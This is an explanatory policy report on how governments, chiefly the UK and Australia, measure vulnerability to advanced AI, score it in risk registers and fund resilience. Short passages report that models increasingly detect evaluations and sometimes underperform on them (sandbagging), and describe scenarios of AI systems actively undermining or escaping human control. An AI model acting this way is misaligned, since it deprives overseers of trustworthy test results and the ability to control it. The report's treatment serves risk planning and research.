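# How governments plan for advanced AI: measuring vulnerability, paying for resilience and acting on uncertain evidence

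## What governments are preparing for and why it is hard to measure

Planning for advanced AI is a branch of public risk management in which governments act ahead of time to limit the harm that the most capable general-purpose AI systems might cause. These systems include agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Officials have to decide which harms to prepare for, find out how badly those harms would hit the country, and pay for measures that would help. The possible harms range from cyberattacks and biological weapons to faulty advice, job losses and AI systems that escape human control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on them in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

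Governments have to spend money preparing for advanced AI before anyone can say how large the risk is. A health ministry that wants its hospitals to survive a serious cyberattack has to buy backup systems, train staff and rebuild networks years before it learns whether the attack will come. Flood planners can use decades of river levels to estimate their risk, but nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI. Money spent on hospital networks also can't be spent on vaccine stockpiles or retraining schemes.

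### The basic terms

On 3 June 2024, a ransomware attack hit Synnovis, which runs blood and other tests for hospitals in south-east London. Ransomware typically locks an organisation's files until it pays. By late September the two worst-affected hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). NHS England warns in its summary of the case, *Synnovis cyber incident*, that the stolen data may also concern patients elsewhere in England. Neither account mentions AI. If the next group of attackers used an AI agent to find the weak point and write the malicious code, planners would describe the attack in terms borrowed from disaster management.

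The attack is the hazard. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016) defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure means the people and assets in the hazard's path, which here are all the hospitals that send samples to the same laboratory. Disaster risk is a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity.

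*Vulnerability* (2017), an entry in the glossary of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people or systems more susceptible to a hazard. A hospital network might be vulnerable because it runs old software, or because six hospitals depend on one laboratory.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) applies this vocabulary to advanced AI and divides capacity into coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Coping capacity is what a society can draw on to absorb a shock, respond to it and recover in the immediate aftermath. Adaptive capacity consists of the policies and other measures that lower the risk over the medium and long term, such as security standards for hospital suppliers. The UN defines coping capacity more broadly, to include good management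 in normal times, but the framework's narrower definition makes the two capacities easier to tell apart.

Coping capacity is easiest to see when something has gone wrong. DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026) describes an October 2026 attack on a hospital in Falls City. Staff switched to paper and the hospital diverted critical patients, but the emergency room stayed open. Diversion only works if another hospital within reach has room and working computers. In London, too, hospitals relied on mutual aid to keep planned operations and transplants going. A good part of a hospital's coping capacity therefore depends on its neighbours, and an attack that hits them all at once removes it.

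These terms overlap. A laboratory's spare testing capacity, for example, could count as either a lack of vulnerability or a form of coping capacity. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response. This would have removed the overlap, but they judged it too difficult to put into practice. Planners who turn the terms into national indicators therefore have to take care not to count the same asset twice.

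Resilience is the umbrella term for a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. For an AI-assisted cyberattack, Bengio and colleagues list multi-factor authentication as a way to resist, separated networks as a way to absorb damage, offline backups as a way to recover, and incident reporting as a way to adapt. The definition in the UN General Assembly's *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* puts more weight on preserving and restoring "essential basic structures and functions". This difference matters when the original structure was itself vulnerable. If six hospitals depended on one laboratory before the attack, restoring that arrangement quickly would count as a successful recovery but would also restore the vulnerability.

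### Changing the AI, or changing the society that meets it

A government can try to make AI systems less dangerous, or it can make the country harder to hurt with them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, locate the difference on a causal chain of five steps. For the hospital attack the chain would run like this:

1. Development: a company trains a model that can find flaws in software.
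2. Diffusion: the model becomes available, to paying customers or as a free download.
3. Use: a criminal group points it at a hospital supplier.
4. Initial harm: the group gets in and locks the files.
5. Impact: surgeons postpone operations, and some patients get worse while they wait.

Changing the AI means acting on its development or diffusion. A company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or release it to a small group first. Adaptation means acting on use, initial harm or impact. Bernardi and colleagues define it as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion, and they sort adaptation measures by the step they act on. One of their examples is backup power for hospitals. They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting.

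Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation largely because it keeps getting cheaper to train a model to a given level of capability. In 2020, training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Controls on any fixed level of capability must therefore cover more and more developers, and eventually perhaps private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues accept that controls aimed only at the leading models may stay workable for longer. The cost of training those models has risen, to hundreds of millions of dollars according to Bengio and colleagues.

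Safeguards also fail once a model is outside its developer's control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its protections with further training. Bengio and colleagues, using data from 2025, put the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated a gap of about three months. For cybersecurity alone, the research group Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of six to seven months. On Epoch AI's estimate, a hospital that is safe only because a company controls access to the best attack tools has about half a year to fix its network.

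Adaptation also has the advantage of leaving useful applications alone. A filter that keeps a model from discussing viruses may stop a terrorist, but it also gets in the way of medical students. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, offers road traffic as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to speed limits, safety campaigns and new attitudes to drink-driving. But the post also credits seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones, which are changes to the car itself. The precedent is therefore better evidence for combining adaptation with changes to the technology than for relying on adaptation alone.

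There are good reasons not to rely on resilience measures. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence that they work in an AI context. Adaptation can also be very slow, and Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Climate policy has long distinguished cutting emissions from adapting to a warmer climate, so it gives some idea of how a budget can be split between prevention and adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance.

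### Where the uncertainty comes from

To estimate the risk to hospitals, a planner would need to know what AI models can do, how fast they will spread and how much harm their use will cause. Each is uncertain for its own reasons, and the uncertainties multiply. For example, if a planner could narrow each of the three to a tenfold range, the estimate of total harm would still span a thousandfold range.

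Tests are one source of uncertainty about what AI models can do. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by shortcuts. More generally, test results before a model's release do not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Developers also have stronger models internally than the ones outsiders can examine.

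Evaluation awareness makes this worse. Evaluators watch a model in a limited number of staged situations and infer how it will behave in many real ones. That inference fails if the model can tell the two apart and behaves differently when tested. Running more tests of the same kind does not fix the problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that experiments have found models underperforming on evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, according to the company's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). Such signs do not prove that the model hid anything, but they do mean that a reassuring test result deserves less weight.

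The spread of AI is easier to measure, but most of the available figures count ordinary users. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week when Bengio and colleagues wrote. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. The hospital planner wants to know about a few criminal groups, which could gain access through a single download or a single theft of a closed model. No such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

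The harm that results from AI use also depends on how well prepared the target is. The same break-in might disrupt a well-prepared hospital for an afternoon and a badly prepared one for several months. Bengio and colleagues also regard it as an open question whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Attackers can exploit such vulnerabilities, but defenders can also patch them.

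### From a model test to real harm: the novice trial

The best experiment so far on that last step comes from biology. AI models do very well on written tests of biological knowledge, which has raised the fear that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, who worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Each participant worked alone on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and assessors judged the results without knowing which group they came from.

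Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure. This difference is well within chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

AI may still have helped. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and generally got further through each procedure. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. Their 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. The experts and experienced forecasters surveyed alongside the trial also expected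 far more, predicting that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish.

The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants had only four hours of training in using AI. Most important for a planner, it tested models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

Results differ for work done at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based tasks. Together, the two results suggest that the hands-on part of the work was still a real barrier for amateurs in 2025, but they don't show whether it remains one.

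Newer models have had weaker tests. The developer Reflection asked novices to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, and compared an early version of its own model with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help, citing a small sample and a significant outlier, but these are reasons to call the result inconclusive. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection's laboratory trials, which are meant for more capable models, are at an early stage.

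More convincing methods generally test older models, so a ministry that insists on randomised trials will get good evidence about models that most people have stopped using. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the delay across medical AI studies. The median randomised trial tested a model that had come out 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints, which researchers post before peer review.

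### Deep uncertainty and the evidence dilemma

The UN's definition of disaster risk assumes that someone can work out the probabilities. Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes. All three problems apply to the hospital attack. There is no record from which to calculate its likelihood. Specialists disagree about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Officials may disagree about how many postponed operations would justify restricting a model that also helps doctors.

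The pace of AI progress is uncertain in the same way. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws on OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from a plateau to an acceleration. The OECD attaches no probabilities to these scenarios and considers the evidence too limited to rule any of them out. Planners therefore cannot simply average across them, but some decision rules do not require agreed probabilities.

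Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

The argument for acting early is mostly about speed and irreversibility. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. Some other damage may also be hard to undo. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of mass job losses leading to political instability, which would be much harder to deal with than the first wave of automation.

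The argument for waiting is that early rules can prove ineffective. Several current regimes use the amount of computing that went into training a model to decide whether it needs extra scrutiny. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing while it answers, and Bengio and colleagues note that this may make such thresholds less effective. Defensive spending can also backfire, because criminals can use the same tools that help hospitals find flaws in their software.

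The novice trial partly supports each argument. A government that had set its biosecurity budget by the experts' forecast would have prepared for a large effect that the trial did not find. A government that cut the budget because of the trial would risk public safety by relying on how models performed in the summer of 2025.

The dilemma is more severe for some measures than for others. Offline backups for a hospital laboratory are worth having against ordinary ransomware, whether or not AI makes attacks worse, so there is little to gain by waiting for better evidence about AI. A ban on releasing a class of models, however, would have serious drawbacks if the danger turned out to be small, and the case for it depends much more on evidence that does not yet exist.

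Xavier argues that institutions should act on the best evidence they have, state openly what they do not know, monitor the results and revise their policies, rather than wait for proof or impose broad restrictions based on speculation. This is sensible, but Xavier has not tested it in any institution. It is also harder to follow than it sounds, because an official who promises to revise a policy as evidence comes in still has to decide beforehand what evidence would be enough to change it.

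## How national risk registers treat AI

Many countries keep a national risk register, a list of the emergencies that could hit the whole country, scored so that officials can compare them. A government preparing for advanced AI would naturally start with the register, because health services and local emergency planners already use it to set priorities. The United Kingdom has a classified version, the National Security Risk Assessment, and a public one, the National Risk Register. The latest public edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026.

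### How officials make an entry

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) includes a cyberattack on the health system among its risks. It explains that each risk has an owner, normally the department that deals with the subject day to day. The owner assesses the risk and, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), must also make sure that someone has planned for it.

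The owner consults experts, discards highly unlikely variations of the event, and writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" describing the worst plausible version. It is a basis for planning rather than a prediction of what will probably happen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the 2026 scenario for the water supply, in which an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and plants destructive software. The company can no longer monitor or control its equipment, and recovery takes several months.

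Owners then estimate the likelihood, meaning the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the assessment period. For floods and accidents, they rely on data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they consider whether anyone has the intention and capability to carry one out, and how vulnerable the targets are. AI can already affect the score at this stage. For example, a model that finds software flaws makes criminals more capable, even if their intentions stay the same.

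The owner then scores the impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. These combine into one overall impact score. The table gives the likelihood bands and two of the impact scales. Likelihood and impact are scored separately, so a risk can score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, or the reverse.

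| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Expert panels, each with an independent chair, review the result. Their members come from government, industry, charities and universities, and they look for weak evidence and for scores that don't match those of similar risks. Officials also rate their confidence in each score.

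Finally, officials plot the risks on a matrix of likelihood against impact. In the public version, they group the most sensitive risks and plot only their average. The 2025 matrix, for example, has no separate point for an attack on hospitals, only one for cyberattacks on infrastructure in general, at 5–25% likelihood and "moderate" impact. A hospital planner cannot tell from it whether the hospital scenario is better or worse than the average.

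### What the 2026 edition says about AI

Defence Online counts seven new risks in the July 2026 edition. None of them is an AI risk as such. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) names these:

- a cyberattack on data infrastructure;
- other disruption to data infrastructure;
- a cyberattack on water infrastructure;
- "digital resilience failure", based on the global IT outage of July 2024;
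- interference in democracy;
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system;
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network.

Defence Online and Infosecurity Magazine also list a cyberattack on police systems, which would make eight unless the government counts it under criminal justice.

AI is most clearly connected to the cyberattacks on data, water and police systems. The UK government warns in the guide that AI can automate attacks, make them faster and lower the barrier to entry, but does not say how much this added to any score. All three risks have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

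AI's link to democratic interference is less direct. That scenario includes online information deteriorating, and the Cabinet Office warns separately that realistic AI deepfakes are spreading false news faster than before. The guide mentions no link to AI for the gas network or the criminal justice system. The 2026 register therefore treats AI mainly as something that makes other emergencies more likely or more severe.

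### Acute and chronic risks

The government leaves AI out of the main list because it classes AI as a chronic risk rather than an acute one. An acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a continuous challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Climate change, for example, is a chronic risk that makes floods more likely.

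Chronic risks last appeared in the register in 2020. They now have their own publication, the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, which covers 26 risks, including "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence". The government argues that conventional scoring suits such risks poorly because they are systemic and long-lasting. Its analysts instead review the literature, run workshops on possible futures and map how the risks affect one another. They also suggest exercises for readers. In one example, AI-designed ransomware makes attacks more frequent and severe, firms try to hire defenders, and a skills shortage leaves many of them exposed. Participants then trace the consequences up to 20 years ahead.

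Treating AI as a chronic risk is reasonable for slow changes, but it produces no score that ministers could compare with the score for a flood. It also suits some AI harms much better than others. In a briefing for a January 2026 debate, the House of Lords Library distinguished two ways of losing control of AI. In passive loss of control, people gradually stop supervising systems that are too fast or opaque to follow, or that they trust too much. This is a chronic risk by the government's definition. In active loss of control, a system undermines the people trying to control it. If such a system suddenly shut down a hospital network, the event would require an emergency response and would meet the definition of an acute risk.

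In February 2026, the MP Iqbal Mohamed raised this gap in a written question, recorded in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, made no commitment. He answered on 25 February that the government keeps all risks under review and already treats AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which does include loss of control.

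The July edition seems to have left this arrangement in place. The UK government still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk in its guide, and the additions it names do not include loss of control. The guide does usefully require risk owners to produce evidence, at every update, of how chronic risks, including AI, worsen acute events. The owner of the hospital scenario therefore has to consider how AI affects it. But this duty applies only to risks already on the list, so it does not help with an unlisted emergency that begins with an AI system.

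### Would loss of control fit the method?

The first difficulty is the time horizon. The Cabinet Office describes risk owners as assessing what might happen "within the next two to five years". The method sets the horizon at five years for non-malicious risks and two for malicious ones, because malicious threats change faster.

An AI-assisted cyberattack clearly falls under the two-year rule for malicious risks. Loss of control would also fall under that rule if someone deliberately built a system to resist control, but it would fall under the five-year rule for accidents if the same behaviour came from a mistake in training. The choice of period can change the likelihood score. A risk with a steady 0.4% chance each year has about a 0.8% chance over two years, which scores 2, and about a 2% chance over five years, which scores 3. Neither period covers a danger that officials expect seven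 years from now.

The United States has looked further ahead. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress asked for expert estimates of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. A 2024 assessment by the research organisation RAND for the Department of Homeland Security treated AI as a separate hazard alongside pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. This gives AI more prominence than the British register does. But the assessment covers only global catastrophes, so it does not compare AI with floods or power cuts, and a 30-year view is of little use in setting next year's budget.

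A low likelihood would not keep loss of control over AI off Britain's national risk register. Under the published method, a risk qualifies if it would do substantial harm at a national level, and there is no minimum likelihood. The lowest likelihood band is "below 0.2%", which includes a civil nuclear accident in the 2025 matrix. Likelihood matters later, when the department responsible for the risk writes the scenario and discards highly unlikely variations. A department could therefore list loss of control and still leave out its most destructive forms.

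The need for a probability is a more serious obstacle. The House of Lords Library reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. Suppose one adviser puts the chance at 0.1%, which is in the lowest band, and another puts it at 10%, which is in the second-highest. The average is about 5%, which neither adviser believes. The impact could be just as hard to score. If the plausible cost ran from £20 million to £20 billion, the economic score could be anything from 2 to 5.

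Still, the government scores other risks that have no good statistical record. The 2025 matrix gives a 5–25% likelihood to a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. For the new digital failure risk, Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. Officials show this uncertainty as lines extending from the plotted point. They could plot loss of control, which the matrix omits, in the same way, and Jarvis's answer indicates that the science department has already written scenarios. A wide range would at least show ministers how little is known about the risk.

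### The wrong pandemic

Covid-19 showed that a country can rank a risk near the top and still prepare badly for it. The UK had long treated a pandemic as one of its most serious risks. In a House of Lords (2023) debate on extreme risks, the opening speaker recalled the official in charge saying that other governments regarded the British risk assessment as a "gold standard". But the planners expected influenza. They had advised that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths, whereas the speaker put the toll at some 211,000 by the time of the debate.

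The influenza scenario was defensible. The UK government explained in the 2025 register that planners assumed a plan for influenza would largely work for any disease that spreads easily through the air. But a lot depended on this assumption. An official who wanted money to prepare specifically for a coronavirus would have had to argue from an estimate of 100 deaths. A House of Lords committee later called the risk-management system "deficient and too inflexible", according to Research Professional News' *Lords committee says UK should become better at anticipating*.

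Even if the forecast had been right, the scoring would have hidden much of the difference. On the current scale, 100 deaths score 3 and anything above 1,000 scores 5, so an event that kills 2,000 people gets the same score for deaths as one that kills 200,000. This is a particular weakness for AI because some of the people most worried about it fear harm far beyond the 1,000-death threshold.

In 2023 the government stopped basing its pandemic scenario on influenza alone, and the Cabinet Office now plans for all five routes of transmission. The 2026 scenario is an unknown pathogen that causes symptoms in up to half the population, with a likelihood of 5–25%. Risk owners can now update an assessment whenever the evidence changes. Roger Hargreaves, who directs the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the National Resilience Committee in July that the Cabinet Office had also become a co-owner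 of risks alongside lead departments (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Angela Eagle, the security minister, said that the Cabinet Office leads on catastrophic risks that spread across sectors.

Planning by route of transmission works because officials don't have to guess the next virus. They might be able to plan for AI in a similar way, by writing separate scenarios for criminals using a model, a widely used model failing, and a system escaping control. They would not have to predict which model would be involved.

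They would also need scenarios in which several things go wrong at once. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?*, published in November 2026, criticises current plans because they deal with one emergency at a time. In the new water scenario, for instance, the attacker disables a single company. If AI makes attacks easy to repeat, planners should also consider what would happen if five companies lost control in the same week. Like hospitals, the companies could not count on help from their neighbours.

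### Why governments keep using registers

The main argument for registers is that they make somebody responsible. Eagle told MPs that the classified assessment gives lead departments clear accountability for every risk (House of Commons, *National Resilience Planning*, 2026). Alex Woodman of the National Fire Chiefs Council suggested to the National Resilience Committee that the government add a lead agency for resilience to the existing structures. Eagle told the committee that the Cabinet Office already coordinates and that departments know their own sectors best. Hargreaves warned that under a wholly separate model people would stop treating resilience as part of their ordinary work. The case for lead departments is fairly convincing for water or hospitals, but weaker for a runaway AI system, which might affect health, energy and banking before anyone could tell which department should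 lead.

Registers also make departments compare risks when they might otherwise avoid doing so. The UK Health Security Agency had never compared all the threats it handles until June 2026, according to its *UKHSA publishes first health security risk assessment in boost to pandemic preparedness*. Departments compete for the same money, and with a common scale each must explain why its own risk deserves a high score. The scores are rough, but without them the best-connected department would have an even greater advantage.

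Outsiders can check a published entry against what the government has done about it. Severe space weather, for example, has been on the register since 2011, and the 2025 assessment gives it a likelihood of 5–25% over five years. The National Audit Office has examined how well the government has prepared for it. Boards can make similar checks. NHS England's *Risk management* records that the organisation's board asked in March 2026 how its preparedness work matched its risk registers, because cyber risk was on its strategic register and pandemic risk was not.

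The register helps only if people use it. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), by the BCI, a professional body for business continuity, finds that only a little over 40% of organisations consult national or industry risk registers when they look for new threats. Even those that do would find no national score for loss of control to use in their planning. In the February answer, Jarvis referred MPs to the science department's register but gave no likelihood, impact or scenario that an auditor could compare with the department's preparations.

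## Measuring a country's vulnerability and capacity

Two countries could list the same AI-assisted cyberattack in their risk registers but suffer very different damage from it if only one has well-defended ministries and spare hospital beds. A register reduces these differences to an impact score, so officials who want to know what to strengthen have to look at vulnerability and capacity directly.

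The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework offers a way to measure a country's vulnerability to advanced AI and its capacity to cope with it. Gandhi and colleagues wrote it for governments that need to set priorities, and for AI developers, who could use it to choose stricter safeguards for countries with weak defences. Many governments already consult national indices of "AI readiness", but most of these measure how well a country could adopt AI, not how well it could withstand harm.

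### How the framework works

When there are few past events to learn from, disaster planners often measure conditions that they expect to matter. Gandhi and colleagues borrow this method, which has two steps:

1. Define the concept. Planners decide which outcome they care about, such as resilience to a cyberattack, and trace how the harm would come about. From this they work out what would make the outcome better or worse.
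2. Choose indicators. Planners find something measurable to stand in for each of these influences. Hospital beds per person, for example, can stand in for the capacity of the health system.

Gandhi and colleagues chose three categories for the first step: vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Some researchers add transformative capacity, meaning lasting changes to how a society works, but the framework treats this as part of adaptive capacity. An example of such a change would be using AI to find and fix software flaws across a country's critical infrastructure.

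For the second step, they drew up indicators for the risk of cyberattacks and the risk of chemical or biological attacks. AI developers already set capability thresholds for both in their safety policies. The table gives some of the indicators.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of people online; share of businesses that suffer incidents | Hospital beds; infant mortality; presence of terrorist groups |
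| Coping capacity | Incident response teams; number of security professionals; share of organisations that install patches | Medical stockpiles; disease surveillance; training for first responders |
| Adaptive capacity | Standards for critical infrastructure; long-term supply of security staff | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term planning for health emergencies |

A few vulnerability indicators apply to both risks, including national income, tax revenue as a share of GDP (a sign of how much the state can do) and measures of democracy and peace.

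Governments can fill in the table in several ways. Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether its hospitals could keep working without computers. It could send a questionnaire to its own officials, who know what plans exist but would be assessing their own work. It could ask outside experts, who are better placed to judge the plans, although a small country may have few of them. Or it could use statistics, which are easier to compare across countries, but only if someone has collected them. Gandhi and colleagues let governments use any of these methods or combine them. A government can then report the results as scores or as labels such as "high readiness".

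### The Australian case

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia because they knew its AI policy and expected to find plenty of public data. They relied on government publications, international indices and academic studies. Four of the figures they found show how an indicator can lead to a spending decision and how easily it can mislead.

Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6. A biological attack could fill hospitals within days, so a real shortage of beds would be a reason to invest in surge capacity, meaning wards that a hospital can open in an emergency and staff to run them. A planner should check the bed count before paying for new wards, because the Australian figure is from a 2023 national source and the OECD average is from a 2020 World Bank series. If the two sources count beds differently, for instance because only one includes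 private hospitals, part of the gap isn't real. Australia also does much better on other indicators of health vulnerability. Its infant mortality was 3.2 per 1,000 births, below the OECD average of 4.0, and it ranked fifth in the world for health-system capacity in the Global Health Security Index, an international assessment of preparedness for epidemics.

In Australia, 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyber incidents, compared with an OECD average of 19.53%. This would support spending on help for ordinary firms, such as advice on backups and faster patching. In a separate survey, 70% of businesses said they took preventive measures, so a large minority may not. However, a high incident rate can also mean that firms are good at noticing attacks, so a country that improved its detection would look more vulnerable on this indicator, at least for a while.

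**Government cybersecurity.** Only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024. It is fairly clear that the government should invest in more security staff and better systems, starting with the bodies that run essential services. This is the most useful of the four figures because it measures government bodies against the government's own requirement, so it needs no foreign comparison. Yet in the same year the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, placed Australia in the top "role-modelling" tier of its Global Cybersecurity Index, so a minister who saw only the index would have had little reason to pay for improvements.

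Laboratories can order custom synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers can screen orders by checking whether the sequence could come from a dangerous pathogen, but Australia did not require them to do this before a sale. A legal requirement, with some money for enforcement, would fix this and would probably cost far less than new hospital wards. Screening makes materials harder to acquire, so it could be useful even if AI makes the laboratory work easier. The novice trial by Hong and colleagues did not include the acquisition step.

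Gandhi and colleagues are cautious about what follows from all this. Their strongest findings are that Australia may have room to improve four things:

- stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies;
- screening of chemical and biological purchases, and training for attacks;
- cybersecurity practices across government;
- the cybersecurity workforce.

The list includes training, though on thin evidence, and leaves out hospital beds and incidents in private businesses. According to a 2019 article, the health command of the Australian Defence Force had run no course on chemical and biological incidents since 2012. In a survey of six Queensland hospitals, two had held such training in the previous year. That sample is too small to describe the whole country, but it justifies surveying the remaining hospitals.

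Almost all of these improvements would also help against ordinary hackers and natural outbreaks. Gandhi and colleagues see this as one of the framework's uses, since it can support measures that are not specific to AI. The framework does not estimate their costs, though. A treasury official could learn from the Australian table that both stockpiles and security staff need attention, but not which would prevent more harm per dollar.

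### Why Australia has no total score

Gandhi and colleagues did not attempt a total score, though ministers would find one convenient for tracking changes from year to year. They described the Australian case as exploratory and wanted mainly to find out what data existed.

The main obstacle they report is the lack of a baseline. They had not defined adequate resilience or collected the same data for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, which show only whether a country is ahead of others. A high rank is not very reassuring if most countries are badly prepared. For example, the Global Health Security Index ranked Australia second in the world on the safe handling of biological research with a score of only 50%, even though Australia had no screening requirement for synthetic DNA.

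Deciding how much weight to give each score is also difficult. Suppose one country scores 90 for disease surveillance and 10 for screening DNA orders, while another scores 50 for both. Their averages are the same, but the first country has a gap in screening that an attacker could exploit. Planners could give screening more weight, but there have been too few comparable attacks to show how much more.

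The choice also depends on values, because someone has to decide how many points of hospital capacity are worth a point of cybersecurity, and a patient might answer differently from a bank. Gandhi and colleagues take seriously the criticism that lists of AI's effects invite trade-offs between things that aren't really comparable. They want the communities that would bear the harm to help decide which risks to include and which to put first.

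A government can avoid part of the baseline problem by using standards it has already set. The 15% figure works this way, and so does a yes-or-no question about DNA screening. Where no standard exists, officials could write one before they collect the data. For example, they could specify how many days a hospital should be able to run on paper. This wouldn't produce a total score, but it would give each department a target.

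### Weak data and missing indicators

Much of the Australian evidence was old. Most of the health scores came from the 2021 edition of the Global Health Security Index, and the national plan for chemical and biological incidents dated from 2018. How much this matters depends on the indicator. The number of hospital beds changes slowly, so a figure from three years ago is still somewhat useful. The share of organisations that have installed the latest security patches can change within weeks, and AI may help attackers exploit unpatched systems sooner.

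The health index also gave detailed scores on separate topics, but Gandhi and colleagues found no cybersecurity index with similarly useful detail, so several of the cyber entries only describe an agency or a strategy. For instance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre runs a round-the-clock incident response service, but the service's existence does not show how many simultaneous attacks it could handle.

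Some of the proxies are poor. To estimate the number of cybersecurity professionals, Gandhi and colleagues used the number of Australian developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Australia had 1.8 million, the 19th most in the world. Many programmers know little about defending a hospital network, so a country could rise on this measure without gaining any security specialists. The table also includes a B-minus that "CLAUDE", apparently Anthropic's AI model, gave the plan for chemical and biological incidents against a NATO standard, and a finance ministry would find it hard to defend a budget based on that grade.

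The categories overlap in practice as well as in theory. Australia's score of 100% for communicating risks to the public appears under both coping capacity and adaptive capacity, so adding up the table would count it twice. The vulnerability category also includes past cyberattacks and the presence of terrorist groups, which are closer to hazards in the UN's terms. It would be better to keep hazards and vulnerabilities separate, because a government deals with terrorist groups through policing and with a shortage of hospital beds through health spending.

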